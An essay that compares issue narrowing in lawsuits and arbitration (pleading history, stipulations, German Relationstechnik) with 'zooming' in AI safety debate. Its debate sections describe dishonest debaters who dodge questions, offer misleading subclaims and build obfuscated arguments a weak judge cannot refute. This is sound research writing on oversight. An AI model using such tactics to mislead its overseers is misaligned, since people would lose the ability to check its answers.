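# Issue narrowing in litigation and arbitration as a precedent for zooming into disputed claims in AI debate

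## Zooming into a disputed claim, and the parts of a lawsuit

Issue narrowing is any procedure that reduces the number or breadth of the issues a court or arbitral tribunal has to decide. A commercial lawsuit may open with dozens of assertions on each side. By the time the court rules, the parties have usually agreed on or dropped most of them, and the ruling concerns the few that remain. AI safety researchers have arrived at a similar technique for AI debate, a method for training or overseeing AI systems. In AI debate, two systems argue opposing sides of a question and a weaker judge, either a person or another model, picks the winner. Below, "debate judge" means whoever decides an AI debate, and "judge" alone means a judge in a court.

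The debaters know things that the debate judge does not, and a full account of their reasons may be too long for anyone to read. Debate researchers deal with this by zooming, which means continuing the debate on one disputed part of an argument, so that the verdict on that part decides the whole. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes debaters who repeatedly zoom in on flaws in each other's arguments until the remaining question is simple enough for a human to judge. A court does something similar when the parties to a lawsuit admit everything except one point.

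### From a whole argument to one subclaim

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate for tasks too complicated for people to check directly. Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Each agent trains to win. The proposal depends on lies being harder to tell than to refute, which Irving and colleagues treated as an empirical question whose answer could vary by setting. In their one experiment, two agents competed to convince a judge, which was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% when it saw six pixels. The result shows that a debate judge can do well on very little information, though pixels are very different from arguments in words.

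The full justification of an answer is shaped like a tree. The answer rests on subclaims, the statements into which a debater breaks a larger claim, and each subclaim rests on further ones. A debate follows a single path from the top of the tree to one leaf at the bottom. Beth Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI, told the podcast host Filan that one path can be informative because one debater has the tree in mind and the other walks down it looking for a flawed leaf. An opponent who knows the subject and wants to win will head for the weakest leaf, so if that leaf is sound, the rest of the tree probably is too. Barnes added that a single transcript proves little, because the opponent may have played badly. Researchers want the verdicts mainly as a training signal, which should reward correct answers over many debates.

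*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, reports on debates that their OpenAI team ran in the second half of 2019 with human debaters, mostly on short physics puzzles. When the debates were unstructured, the dishonest debater ignored questions or pretended not to understand them, and kept repeating the most compelling part of the case. Even clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate could not reliably find the right answer. The team therefore made the debaters choose one claim and its objection, and limited the next round to that dispute.

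In the worked example, two debaters dispute how many prime numbers (whole numbers above 1 divisible only by 1 and themselves) there are up to 20. The dishonest debater claims nine and the honest debater eight. Only four primes lie between 11 and 20, so the dishonest debater must claim five up to 10. The honest debater accepts the four but disputes the five, so the debate moves to the numbers up to 10, and then to those from 6 to 10.

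| Range in dispute | Dishonest count | Honest count | Left undisputed at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 20 | 9 | 8 | nothing yet |
| up to 10 | 5 | 4 | four primes from 11 to 20 |
| above 5, up to 10 | 2 | 1 | three primes up to 5 |

The debate judge now has to check five numbers: 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. Only 7 is prime, so the honest debater wins the last round, and with it the debate. The winning answer is "eight", but the judge has not counted eight primes and was never asked whether 2, 3, 5, 11, 13, 15, 17 or 19 is prime. The judge may read the earlier rounds for context but rules on the final one.

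Narrowing the dispute saves little work with twenty numbers, since anyone could check them all. Irving and colleagues describe the same game over an enormous range, where each round halves the disputed part, so thirty rounds reduce about a billion numbers to one. The debate judge adds and subtracts along the way and tests one number for primality at the end.

The ambiguity of "between" nearly let the dishonest debater avoid refutation in the small example. If "between 5 and 10" includes 5, the last subclaim is true, because 5 and 7 are both prime. But 5 is then counted in both the lower and upper ranges, so the subtotals no longer add up to five separate primes. The honest debater asked for a definition, and the dishonest debater chose "above 5, up to and including 10", which makes the subclaim false. If the dishonest debater had included 5, the honest debater would have accepted the count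 and attacked the step from the subclaims to the larger claim.

### The parts of a lawsuit

A company delivers a batch of industrial pumps under a contract that requires a pressure rating of 10 bar. The buyer does not pay, so the seller (the plaintiff) sues the buyer (the defendant) for the price. The seller's claim is its demand for a remedy on a legal ground, here the price due under the contract. To succeed, the seller must show each element of the claim: that the parties had a contract, that it delivered the pumps, that the pumps met the agreed pressure rating, and that the price is still unpaid. The buyer admits the contract, the delivery and the non-payment, and contests only whether the pumps met the rating.

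Lists of this kind come from the law, not from the parties. Massachusetts's standard jury instruction, *Contracts* (2024), requires a plaintiff to prove a binding contract, the plaintiff's own performance (or an excuse for not performing), the defendant's breach, and damages that the breach caused. The pump list divides the same material a little differently. Delivery and the rating are both part of the seller's performance, and the unpaid price is both the buyer's breach and the seller's loss.

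An issue is a point of fact or law that one party asserts and the other denies, and that bears on the outcome. The seller and the buyer may disagree about how politely the delivery driver behaved, but that is not an issue, because it has no bearing on the outcome. The rating is the only issue in the suit.

How much pressure the pumps held on a test bench is a question of fact, to be answered with evidence about the world. What a clearly worded contract obliges the seller to supply is usually a question of law. Suppose the contract asks for pumps "rated to 10 bar". One has to read the contract to decide whether this means a brief peak or continuous running, and test the pumps to find out whether they managed either. Legal scholars concede that the line between fact and law is hard to draw in theory. In practice it determines who decides, because juries generally decide questions of fact and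 judges decide questions of law. It also affects later cases, since a ruling on law may serve as a precedent and a finding of fact generally does not.

In a jury trial, the judge decides which evidence the jury may hear and explains the law that applies, according to *Civil Cases*, the U.S. federal judiciary's public guide. The jury then decides whether the defendant is responsible and how much the defendant must pay. In a bench trial, which has no jury, the judge does both jobs. American parties have a constitutional right to a jury in many civil cases. In most other countries, a judge or a panel of judges decides civil disputes without a jury.

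The burden of proof determines who loses if the evidence leaves the matter open. It lies with the plaintiff, here the seller, so the buyer need not prove that the pumps were defective. (American sales law shifts this burden to a buyer who has accepted the goods, but the pump example keeps it with the seller for simplicity.) The standard of proof sets how convincing the evidence must be. Civil courts in the United States require a preponderance of the evidence, which means that the plaintiff's version is more likely true than not. In its *Preliminary Instructions to the Jury in a Civil Case*, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Virginia asks jurors to picture both sides' evidence on a pair of scales, which the plaintiff must tip somewhat in its favor. If the scales stay level, the defendant wins. Criminal courts require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, a much higher standard.

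A trial is the hearing at which witnesses testify and a judge or jury finds the facts. U.S. Courts' *Appeals* explains that the party that loses in a federal trial court is normally entitled to appeal, and that the appeal court's decision is usually final. It adds that appellate courts hear no witnesses, take no new evidence and have no jury. Their judges consider whether the proceedings were fair and whether the trial court applied the law properly. If the jury believed the seller's engineer about the test bench, the buyer cannot bring a better engineer to the appeal.

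In arbitration, the parties agree, often in the original contract, to have private decision-makers settle their dispute instead of a court. There are typically one or three arbitrators and no jury, so the arbitrators decide questions of both fact and law. Their decision, called the award, binds the parties much as a judgment would. The parties can also shape the procedure more than a court would allow. The loser can rarely appeal in the ordinary sense, because courts set awards aside only on narrow grounds, such as an unfair hearing or a tribunal that exceeded its powers. An arbitrator's mistake about the pumps will therefore usually stand.

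### When one point settles the whole

In both the pump trial and the prime debate, someone decides a small question and everyone treats a large one as answered. That inference is good if what the parties left undisputed is true, the whole claim follows from its parts, and whoever decides the narrow point gets it right.

Courts do not verify what the parties leave undisputed. Under the Massachusetts instruction, when the parties have agreed on some elements, jurors "may treat them as already proven by the plaintiff" and should concentrate on the rest. The jury cannot tell whether the buyer conceded delivery because the pumps arrived, because counting crates was not worth a lawyer's time, or because nobody in the warehouse checked.

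Debate researchers rely on an assumption at the same point. Barnes and colleagues asked their debate judges to suppose that at least one debater is perfectly honest, which implies that anything both debaters accept is true. They concede that nothing guarantees an honest debater, but argue that the assumption has to work only when one is present. If honesty then wins more often than not, the best strategy is to be honest, and verdicts between two liars do not change that. This is a reasonable argument about where training should end up, but during training, both sides of a particular debate may still share a mistake.

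An honest party can also leave a falsehood standing because it cannot find it. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, illustrate this with RSA-2048, a very large number. A known test proves that the number has prime factors without revealing them. A dishonest debater who denies it can pick some number X and offer two subclaims, that no prime factor is smaller than X and that none is larger. The honest debater knows that at least one is false, but would have to factor the number to say which. It has to guess, and a wrong guess leaves the false subclaim undisputed. Barnes and Christiano call this example simplistic, but they report that they could build similar arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying. These are called obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments with so many plausible steps that neither debater can find the wrong one. The buyer of the pumps is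 in a better position because it has only four elements to look into and can put a pump on a test bench.

How much an undisputed error matters depends on how the parts combine. The seller must prove all four elements, so if the jury finds that the pumps fell short of the rating, the seller loses whether or not the admitted elements were true. If the jury finds that the pumps met the rating, the seller wins, and an error in any of the three elements it did not examine would make that verdict wrong. In the primes example the counts are added, so an undisputed error can make the verdict wrong whichever way the disputed count is decided. If there were five primes from 11 to 20 instead of four, the dishonest total of nine would be right even though only four primes are below 10.

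Li and colleagues use the term "aggregator" for the rule that turns answers about the parts into an answer about the whole, and they assume that everyone agrees on it before the debate begins. The simplest aggregator is the one in contract law, where the claim holds if every part holds. Another is a majority vote, as when a statistical method counts as sound because most of the correct published work supports it. Li and colleagues point out that a majority of 50 papers in 99 is very fragile, since one bad paper overturns the conclusion and an opponent would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. With two thirds of the papers in favour, checking a few at random is enough. A contract claim is as fragile as the bare majority, but it has few elements to check.

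The law fixes the elements in advance, so the seller cannot invent a list that suits it. A debater who breaks up a claim, by contrast, chooses the pieces. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could offer subclaims that were all correct and still carried a misleading implication, so an honest opponent who had to pick one subclaim had nothing to attack. Litigants have the same freedom below the level of the elements. The seller might produce a genuine certificate showing that the pumps reached 10 bar for one minute, and point to a genuine contract that says "rated to 10 bar". If the contract means 10 bar all day, the seller has not shown that the pumps met it, and a buyer who disputes only the certificate misses the flaw in the argument.

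Uncertainty makes the step from parts to whole even less secure. The Massachusetts instruction applies the preponderance standard to each element separately. Suppose the buyer contested delivery as well as the rating, and the jury thought each element 60% likely. Each element meets the standard, so the seller wins, although the chance that both are true is only 36% if they are independent. Lawyers call this the conjunction problem. It disappears when only one element is in dispute and the admitted elements really are certain, so narrowing has a benefit besides saving time.

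Even when a dispute has been narrowed to one point, the decision on that point can be wrong. A civil jury that follows its instructions perfectly will still be wrong in some close cases, because "more likely than not" tolerates a good deal of doubt. A debate judge also faces skilled persuaders. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) uses debates based on detective stories, in which one language model accuses the real culprit and another accuses an innocent suspect, both drawing on the same story. It tests whether one side's argumentative tactics pull the verdict toward that side, and concludes, as its title says, that cognitive biases compromise debate. These debates do not test zooming, since the judge hears six speeches about the entire case and never gets a single small question to decide. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more hopeful,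 judging by its title, but addresses a narrower question. It tests whether debate gives a weaker judge a more accurate signal than hearing a single adviser or seeing the answer alone, in fields where someone can verify the answer.

A small question can still be hard to judge, however. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments for some of their physics puzzles, the disagreements at the bottom of the tree were over differences such as 100% versus 96%. A debate judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a point to favour the honest side, and Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably unreasonable to ask.

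## Pleadings: exchanging assertions until one point is contested

The buyer of the pumps narrowed the suit by choice when it admitted the contract, the delivery and the non-payment. For several centuries the English common-law courts (the ordinary royal courts) made narrowing compulsory. The parties had to exchange pleadings, their formal statements of claim and defence, each answering the other's last statement until one affirmed a single point and the other denied it. The court then tried only that point. Lawyers at first pleaded aloud before the judges. Blume (1949), in *Theory of Pleading*, dates the gradual change to written drafts to the 1500s and 1600s.

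Perry's *Common-Law Pleading*, an 1897 American textbook that restates the rules the English lawyer Stephen set out in the 1820s, contrasts English pleading with procedure derived from Roman law. Under Roman-style procedure, each party told its whole story and the court had to pick out the real questions. English judges made the parties identify those questions themselves. Perry offers several explanations. Judges who heard cases orally could not remember many points. The courts also used different kinds of trial for different kinds of question, so they had to know the question before they could choose the trial. And the earliest jurors were neighbours who already knew some of the facts, so the sheriff needed to know exactly what had happened, and where, to summon the right people.

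### Three ways to answer

The plaintiff opened with the declaration, which stated every element of the claim. The opponent then had three possible replies. A demurrer disputed the law by arguing that the alleged facts, even if true, gave the other side no right. A traverse denied a fact. A confession and avoidance admitted the facts but added a new one that took away their effect. A demurrer or a traverse ended the exchange, because one side now affirmed what the other denied. After a confession and avoidance, the other side had to answer and had the same three choices. The statements had names up to the seventh, the surrebutter, but the exchange could continue beyond it.

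In the pump case, the buyer's options would have looked like this:

| Buyer's reply | Its content | What the buyer admits by making it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demurrer | These facts do not entitle the seller to the price | Every fact in the declaration | The judges |
| Traverse | The pumps did not meet the rating | Contract, delivery, non-payment | A jury |
| Confession and avoidance | The seller later gave up its right to the price | Every fact in the declaration | Nobody yet, because the seller must answer |

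Suppose the seller's lawyer had forgotten to state that the pumps met the rating. The buyer could demur, and the seller would get a chance to add the missing statement. If the seller declined, the court would take the contract, the delivery and the non-payment as true and decide whether those three facts were enough. If they were, the buyer would lose the whole suit. It could not then dispute the delivery, because a party who chose to argue the law conceded that it had no ground for denying the facts.

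The traverse produces the suit as the previous section described it, with a jury that hears evidence about pressure and nothing else.

In the confession and avoidance, the buyer agrees that it ordered, received and never paid for pumps that met the rating, but pleads that the seller afterwards signed a release, a document giving up the debt. The seller might demur, if the release had a legal flaw, or deny signing it. Or it might admit signing but plead that it did so only because the buyer had threatened violence. If the buyer denies the threat, the parties have reached their issue. The jury decides whether the buyer made the threat, and that settles who gets the price of the pumps. Nobody tests whether the pumps met the rating, because the buyer gave up that point when it pleaded the release. As Blume explains it, the reasoning was that a party who could have denied the facts would presumably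 have done so.

Perry prints a longer example, borrowed from another textbook. A sues Z on a written bond for $1,000. Z answers that he was under age when he signed, that the loan was usurious, that the bond is not his, and that A later released him from it. A objects that Z may give only one answer. The court agrees, and Z chooses the release. A replies that Z extracted the release by threats, and also that A had left it with a third person, to take effect only if Z delivered a horse the next day, which Z did not do. Z objects to the two replies, so A has to choose and keeps the one about the horse. Z rejoins that he offered the horse and A refused it. A first demurs, arguing that Z should also have claimed to be ready to deliver it ever since. When the court seems unpersuaded, A withdraws the demurrer and denies that Z made the offer. A jury finds that Z made no offer, and A recovers the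 $1,000 with interest.

Like the debate over prime numbers, the exchange ends in a verdict on one small question that decides a much larger one. But the prime debate only divided up the original claim, whereas most rounds of the bond case introduced a new fact. Whether Z offered a horse isn't part of the claim that he owed $1,000 under the bond, and it matters only because of the answers that led to it.

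### One point, and no change of ground

Two further rules kept the exchange to a single line of argument. The rule against duplicity barred a party from giving two answers to one claim when either would have been enough. In one case a defendant objected that the plaintiff was an outlaw, whom the law did not allow to sue, and cited ten judgments of outlawry against him. The court rejected the plea as double because one judgment would have been enough to bar the suit. The rule applied to each claim separately, so a defendant facing two claims in one suit could raise a different defence to each. Several defendants could also each plead for themselves.

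The rule against departure stopped a party from abandoning its earlier position. Perry describes a man who had bound himself to obey an arbitration award if he received it by a certain date. When the other side sued, he pleaded that the arbitrators had made no award. The plaintiff replied that they had made one and had tendered it in time. The defendant then answered that they had not tendered it in time. The court held that he had changed his position, since this answer implied that an award existed. He should have relied on the late tender from the start. In the pump suit, a buyer who had pleaded the release could not respond to the allegation of a threat by claiming that the pumps had failed at 8 bar.

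Perry defends the rule by arguing that it brings pleading to an end. Parties who keep to their ground will have stated all the facts they rely on after a few exchanges, but they could continue almost indefinitely if they were allowed to shift ground whenever they were in trouble. The OpenAI team's rule that each round must stay on one chosen claim is a related restriction.

The courts also checked the wording of denials, because a badly worded issue could lead to the wrong result even when the jury answered it correctly. In one case, a shipowner claimed on an insurance policy, stating that the ship had sunk with its tackle, guns, boat and other equipment. The insurer denied that the ship and all these items had sunk. The judges rejected this issue because if the jury found that even one anchor had arrived safely, it would have had to find for the insurer, although the owner was entitled to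 payment for whatever was lost. The insurer had to deny that the ship or any of the items had sunk.

### Why the system collapsed

The single-issue rule hurt anyone who had more than one good answer. If Z had been under age when he signed the bond, he had a defence, but once he relied on the release, no jury would hear it. He conceded three points only because the rules allowed him one answer, so his silence about his age was not evidence that he was of age.

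Blume concludes that the scheme collapsed because restricting a defendant to one defence was unfair. In 1705 Parliament let defendants, with the court's permission, plead as many defences to a claim as they had. The old rule still applied to every later stage, so a plaintiff could give only one answer to each defence. Perry notes that this was defendants' chief reason for pleading a specific defence. For example, a defendant who pleaded a release could make a plaintiff with several good replies choose one.

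Defendants in land disputes went further, with a device called express colour. A defendant sued for entering someone's field could deny the trespass, but he might then have to prove every step of his own title to a jury. Instead, he could pretend that the plaintiff held the field under a defective grant, then set out his own title step by step as a new fact that overrode that grant. The plaintiff could not contest the pretence. He could either dispute the legal validity of the defendant's title before the judges or deny one step of it, which meant admitting the others. If he denied a step, the defendant had to prove only that step.

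Mistakes by lawyers caused a different kind of failure. A plaintiff had to sue under the correct form of action, chosen from a fixed list of legal categories. Nelson, in *The Reform of Common Law Pleading in Massachusetts 1760-1830*, a 1973 study of surviving court records, found suits that ended because the plaintiff had chosen wrongly. One plaintiff sued in "trespass" over blocked water to a mill dam, when he should have sued in "case", the category for indirect harm. Another court threw out a writ in 1761 because its title referred to a "review" of an earlier proceeding once instead of twice. These plaintiffs lost time and money, but they could normally start again. Litigation was already expensive. In one suit of 1774 the plaintiff recovered 30 shillings in damages, and the costs came to more than £24, about sixteen times as much. Nelson attributes such costs to court fees and the right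 to a second trial as well as to the pleading rules.

A mistake in the pleadings could also matter after the trial. In a Massachusetts case of 1808, the plaintiff pleaded that the defendant had agreed to "transport" some linens at his own risk. The written agreement used the words "dispose of" instead, and the court set the verdict aside. English royal commissioners described a deliberate abuse in 1851. A defendant would notice that the plaintiff had left out a necessary statement, keep quiet, and contest the other facts at trial. If he lost, he would point out the omission, which the plaintiff could no longer correct.

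Selden, a New York judge who admired common-law pleading, described its strengths and weaknesses in *Knowles v. Gee* (1850). He thought that almost every dispute depends on one or two points, and that pleading was admirably suited to finding them. The method worked when lawyers applied the rules skilfully, but otherwise the parties could end up with an issue that missed the real merits, and the court would decide the case on it anyway. He believed the system fell because of the advantage this gave to skilful pleaders.

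For much of the system's history, though, a defendant could avoid it. Each form of action had a general issue, a catch-all denial such as "not guilty" or "he did not promise". It was originally a true denial of the declaration, but judges gradually let defendants who used it prove almost anything that showed they were not liable, including a release or a payment, which should have required a confession and avoidance. In the pump suit, the buyer could answer that it owed nothing, and the seller would go to trial without knowing whether it had to prove the delivery or the pressure, or answer a release that the buyer had never mentioned. Perry, following Stephen, suggests that judges tolerated this because they thought the strict rules more subtle than justice required.

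Plaintiffs could be nearly as vague, since a common form of claim stated only that the defendant owed money for "goods sold and delivered". Nelson found that defendants in Massachusetts before the Revolution rarely pleaded anything more specific than the general issue. They sometimes deliberately pleaded the wrong general issue so they could lose quickly in the lower court and appeal for a fresh trial in a higher one.

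### The Hilary Rules

In 1833 Parliament authorised the English judges to reform pleading so that the questions put to juries would be more precise. The judges issued new rules in Hilary term, the winter sitting, of 1834. Each general issue now denied only a particular fact or group of facts, and a defendant had to plead any new fact separately. A buyer could no longer rely on a release at trial without having pleaded it.

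The commissioners who recommended this were addressing a real problem, but their reform revived an older one. Blume quotes the legal scholar Whittier, who estimated in 1918 that courts had decided a question of pleading in one case in six under the common-law system and one in four under the Hilary Rules. Published law reports favour cases with a disputed legal point, so these fractions are a poor guide to ordinary lawsuits. The increase is still significant because the reform was meant to make trials simpler. When a court can reject a pleading for imprecision, each side has a reason to accuse the other of being imprecise, and those accusations become issues that have nothing to do with the pumps.

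Historians disagree about how much harm the rules did. Nelson calls their effect minimal, but cites an argument that they delayed real reform by another 20 years. Parliament overhauled the system in a series of statutes starting in 1852, and abandoned common-law pleading with the Judicature Acts of 1873 and 1875.

### From codes to the Federal Rules

New York's legislature had already adopted a code in 1848, largely the work of the lawyer David Dudley Field, that abolished the forms of action and cut pleading to a complaint, an answer and a reply. A plaintiff had to state the facts of the claim in ordinary language. A defendant had to deny specifically each allegation that it disputed, and the court took the rest as true. The code had no general issue, but the legislature restored a general denial the following year. In 1852 it removed the reply except where the defendant made a counterclaim.

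Code pleading, like the old system, aimed to show the parties and the court what was in dispute before the trial, but it produced its own technicalities. In *Knowles v. Gee*, Selden ruled that a party must plead the facts essential to its claim and leave out facts that were merely evidence for them. This distinction is workable for the pumps, where "the pumps met the rating" is essential and "an engineer watched the gauge on Tuesday" is evidence. In other cases it is much less clear, and courts came to disagree about which facts a pleader had to state and which it had to leave out.

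The drafters of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which have governed the US federal trial courts since 1938, gave up on using pleadings to narrow disputes. They required only a "short and plain statement" of the claim from the plaintiff. *Reinvigorating Pleadings* (Kourlis, Singer and Knowlton, 2010) describes the approach they adopted instead, in which parties would learn of each other's evidence through discovery, the compulsory exchange of documents and testimony before trial. Judges would manage the case and use summary judgment to dispose of points not genuinely in dispute.

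Some judges soon objected. James Alger Fee complained in 1948 that even after all the preliminary steps, the parties might not know what questions the court would decide. A conference of judges from the western states recommended in 1952 that plaintiffs again have to plead the facts of their claim. In New York, Archie Dawson said in 1958 that filing a complaint in effect let the plaintiff put the defendant through expensive discovery. They argued that discovery cannot narrow a dispute efficiently when nobody knows what the dispute is about, because a careful lawyer will then ask about everything. The Supreme Court nevertheless endorsed the lenient standard in *Conley v. Gibson* (1957), and that standard lasted half a century.

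Kourlis and colleagues call the removal of narrowing from the pleadings a serious mistake. They cite a survey in which 71% of experienced American trial lawyers believed that lawyers use discovery to force settlements. The survey measured lawyers' opinions about other lawyers' motives, and the article argues for making parties plead facts again, so the evidence is not neutral. Still, it is plausible that discovery has this effect. If finding out what the issues are costs more than the claim is worth, the parties will settle regardless of who is right, before a court can narrow the dispute.

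### Silence and plausibility

One part of the old method survives almost unchanged in Rule 8(b)(6) of the Federal Rules. A party that must answer a pleading admits any allegation it does not deny, except one about the amount of damages. If the seller alleges delivery on 3 March and the buyer's answer does not mention it, the delivery is no longer in dispute.

Medieval and early modern pleaders faced a stricter version. Perry describes a plaintiff who sued over the felling of three hundred trees. The defendant offered an excuse for a hundred and was silent about the other two hundred. The plaintiff could take judgment for the two hundred at once, but if he carried on arguing about the hundred without doing so, the entire action lapsed.

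Blume, writing in 1949, explains that when a defendant failed to answer at all, the judge had to decide for the plaintiff on everything except the amount of damages, even if the admitted facts appeared to be untrue. Federal judges now have some discretion to look into the facts before they enter such a judgment. The rule is tolerable because the defendant had notice and a strong financial reason to object.

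Today's defendants can also avoid the trap easily. The Federal Rules allow a party to deny everything in good faith, and to state that it lacks the knowledge to admit or deny, which counts as a denial. A party may also plead alternative and even inconsistent defences. The buyer can therefore maintain that it never received the pumps, and that if it did, they failed at 8 bar. Z lacked this freedom in the bond case. But an answer drafted by a careful lawyer may therefore leave most of the complaint in dispute.

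Two Supreme Court decisions made the opening stage more demanding. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), telephone and internet customers accused the large regional phone companies of conspiring not to compete. Their main evidence was that none of the companies had entered the others' territory. The Court held that a complaint must contain enough facts to make the claim plausible, and found that this one did not, because each company had its own obvious reason to stay out of the others' territory. In *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009), a Pakistani man detained by the US government after the attacks of 11 September 2001 alleged that the Attorney General and the director of the FBI had approved his harsh treatment because of his religion and origin. The Court rejected his complaint five to four and made clear that the plausibility test applies to civil suits generally.

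To apply the test, a judge first sets aside statements that merely assert a legal conclusion, such as "the defendants conspired". The judge then takes the remaining facts as true and asks whether they plausibly suggest that the defendant is liable. Liability need not be probable, but it must be more than merely possible. Suppose the buyer sues several pump makers for fixing prices and alleges only that they all raised prices in the same month. A rise in the cost of steel would explain that equally well, so the claim fails. If the buyer also alleges that the makers' sales directors met the week before and exchanged price lists, the claim probably survives.

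Kourlis and colleagues see these decisions as attempts to make up for the fact that pleadings no longer narrow disputes. They succeed only in part. A court that applies the plausibility test can remove a weak claim before discovery begins, as the old judges could on a demurrer. But a complaint that passes may still contain a hundred allegations, and the defendant may still deny all of them. The test also requires a judge to decide what is plausible before the plaintiff has had access to the defendant's files. That is a particular difficulty in cases like *Twombly* and *Iqbal*, where the defendants hold the best evidence of an agreement or a motive.

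### The German method: assume it is true, then ask whether it matters

German civil judges let the parties write what they like, then narrow the dispute using a method called Relationstechnik, which future judges and lawyers learn in practical training after their university degree. The judge first assumes that the claimant's whole account is true and asks whether the claim follows in law. If it does not, the claimant loses without the court taking evidence. If it does, the judge assumes instead that the defendant's account is true and asks whether it would defeat the claim. If it would not, the claimant wins, again without evidence. The judge takes evidence only if the claim would succeed on the claimant's account and fail on the defendant's, and then only on the disputed facts that make the difference.

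In the pump case, the seller asserts that the pumps held 10 bar for one minute. If the judge reads the contract as requiring 10 bar in continuous use, the claim fails without any test, even if the seller's assertion is true. If the contract requires only a brief peak, the claim follows. The buyer asserts that the pumps burst at 8 bar, that the invoice came late and that the delivery driver was rude. Even if true, the lateness and the rudeness would not release the buyer from paying, so the judge ignores them whether or not the seller disputes them. Burst pumps would release the buyer, so the judge appoints an expert to find out what pressure the pumps can hold. If the expert cannot tell, the burden of proof settles the case.

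Both of the judge's opening questions resemble a demurrer. But an English defendant who demurred gave up the right to contest the facts, while the German judge assumes them only for the test, so the parties give up nothing. They can raise as many points as they wish, because the judge discards the irrelevant ones. In Germany too, the court generally treats a fact as admitted if the other side does not dispute it.

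The judge must read everything and match two accounts that may be organised differently. Selden criticised Roman-style procedure for this in 1850, writing that it left the courts to put the parties' "complex allegations" in order and that the summaries lawyers prepared to help would often be poor. German lawyers now file briefs that respond to earlier briefs, and the assertions about a disputed fact may be scattered across several of them.

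Around 2020 a working group of senior German judges proposed a remedy, the Basisdokument (basic document). The parties would write their cases into one shared electronic file, with the claimant's version of each event beside the defendant's, so that a judge could quickly see which statements the other side had not answered. Researchers at the University of Regensburg built a prototype, which regional courts in Bavaria and Lower Saxony have tried in practice.

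The layout does the clerical part of Relationstechnik and leaves the legal part to the judge. It shows that the parties disagree about the driver's manners, but a judge has to recognize that the disagreement is irrelevant. It also doesn't prevent a defendant from disputing every entry, as American defendants can. Much depends on how strictly courts enforce the format. If they are lenient, lawyers may paste their old briefs into the boxes. If they reject entries for being too long or in the wrong place, they risk repeating the experience of 1834, when stricter rules about form led to more disputes about form.

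## Stipulations, admissions and pretrial conferences

American pleadings can leave most of a complaint in dispute, so much of the narrowing happens later, when the parties agree not to contest a point or a judge presses them to say whether they really dispute it.

### What a stipulation binds

The lawyers in the pump suit might sign a page stating that the seller delivered forty pumps on 3 March and that each pump held 10 bar for one minute at the factory. With this stipulation, the seller no longer needs the delivery driver or the factory engineer as witnesses. The judge tells the jurors to accept both facts, and neither side may offer evidence against them. Appeal courts also hold parties to their stipulations, as the US Supreme Court did with a student group in *Christian Legal Society v. Martinez* (2010). A judge may release a party that agreed by honest mistake, but usually only if holding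 the party to the stipulation would be seriously unjust. The stipulation does not bind outsiders, so a worker injured by one of the pumps can still try to prove in his own suit that it never held 10 bar.

Agreements about the law, however, do not bind courts. If both lawyers overlooked the statute that puts the burden of proof on a buyer who has accepted the goods, and agreed that the seller had to prove the rating, the judge could apply the statute anyway. In *Swift & Co. v. Hocking Valley Railway* (1917), a railway had charged a meat company for leaving its railway cars standing on a track. For the appeal, the parties agreed to treat the track as the meat company's private track, although a contract in the record indicated otherwise. The Supreme Court rejected the agreement because the parties could neither bind it on the legal effect of the contract nor have it decide a fictitious case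 based on an untrue assumption.

One reason for the difference is that a precedent affects people who had no part in the agreement. The parties therefore control many of the facts, but the court controls the rule that turns them into a verdict. In the AI debates that Li and colleagues describe, both sides have already accepted that rule, the aggregator, so the question of who would correct a wrong one does not arise. Judges have less control in practice than in theory, because they do not have to research every legal point the parties agree on.

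### Requests for admission

Under Rule 36 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a party can also send its opponent a list of written statements and ask it to admit each one. The statements can concern facts, the genuineness of documents, or how the law applies to the facts. The seller can therefore ask the buyer to admit that the pumps held 10 bar on a particular day, and also that they conformed to the contract.

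The buyer has 30 days to admit each statement, deny it, or explain in detail why it can do neither. It can plead ignorance only after making a reasonable inquiry, which is a stricter rule than the one for its answer to the complaint. If a statement is partly true, the buyer must admit the true part. It may not refuse to answer merely because it thinks the point should go to trial.

If the buyer does not respond within 30 days, it admits everything on the list. The court then treats those statements as conclusively established, so the seller could win without a trial even though nobody had tested a pump. The buyer can ask to withdraw the admission, and the judge may agree if withdrawal would help the court reach the merits and would not prejudice the seller in proving its case. A seller that had relied on the admission and scrapped its test pumps would have a good objection. The admission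 applies only to this lawsuit, so making one is less risky.

If the buyer denies that the pumps held 10 bar and the seller later proves that they did, Rule 37 makes the buyer pay the reasonable expense of that proof, including lawyers' fees. The buyer doesn't have to pay if the point was of no substantial importance, if it had reasonable grounds to think it might win on the point, or if it had another good reason for the denial. Most lawsuits settle before anyone proves anything, which limits the penalty's effect.

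The federal rule also sets no limit on the number of statements. A lawyer can send several hundred, partly in the hope that the other side will miss the deadline. This works best against people who have no lawyer. An experienced opponent will reply on time with qualified denials, which leave the dispute no narrower.

### Refusing a concession

A party may prefer to prove a fact that its opponent is ready to concede. Suppose the injured worker sues the seller, and the seller offers to stipulate that the pump was defective and argue only about compensation. The worker's lawyer may have emails showing that managers knew about the defect, and jurors who read them will probably award more. The seller offers the concession to keep the emails from the jury. In a civil case it can admit fault in its answer, and the judge may then exclude the emails, though the lawyers will argue about whether they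 are still relevant to another issue.

Criminal prosecutors have more freedom to refuse stipulations, as the Supreme Court explained in *Old Chief v. United States* (1997). Johnny Lynn Old Chief faced charges of assault and of possessing a gun after a conviction for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison. The earlier crime was also an assault, and it had caused serious injury. He offered to concede that he had such a conviction so that the jurors would not learn what it was for. The prosecutor refused, the trial judge let the jury see the record of the earlier assault, and the jury convicted him.

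Justice Souter, writing for a majority of five, began with the general rule that prosecutors may prove their case with evidence of their own choosing, and a defendant cannot force them to accept a bare admission instead. "A syllogism is not a story", he wrote. Jurors need a connected account of what happened before they will take the serious step of convicting someone, and they may hold gaps in that account against the prosecution.

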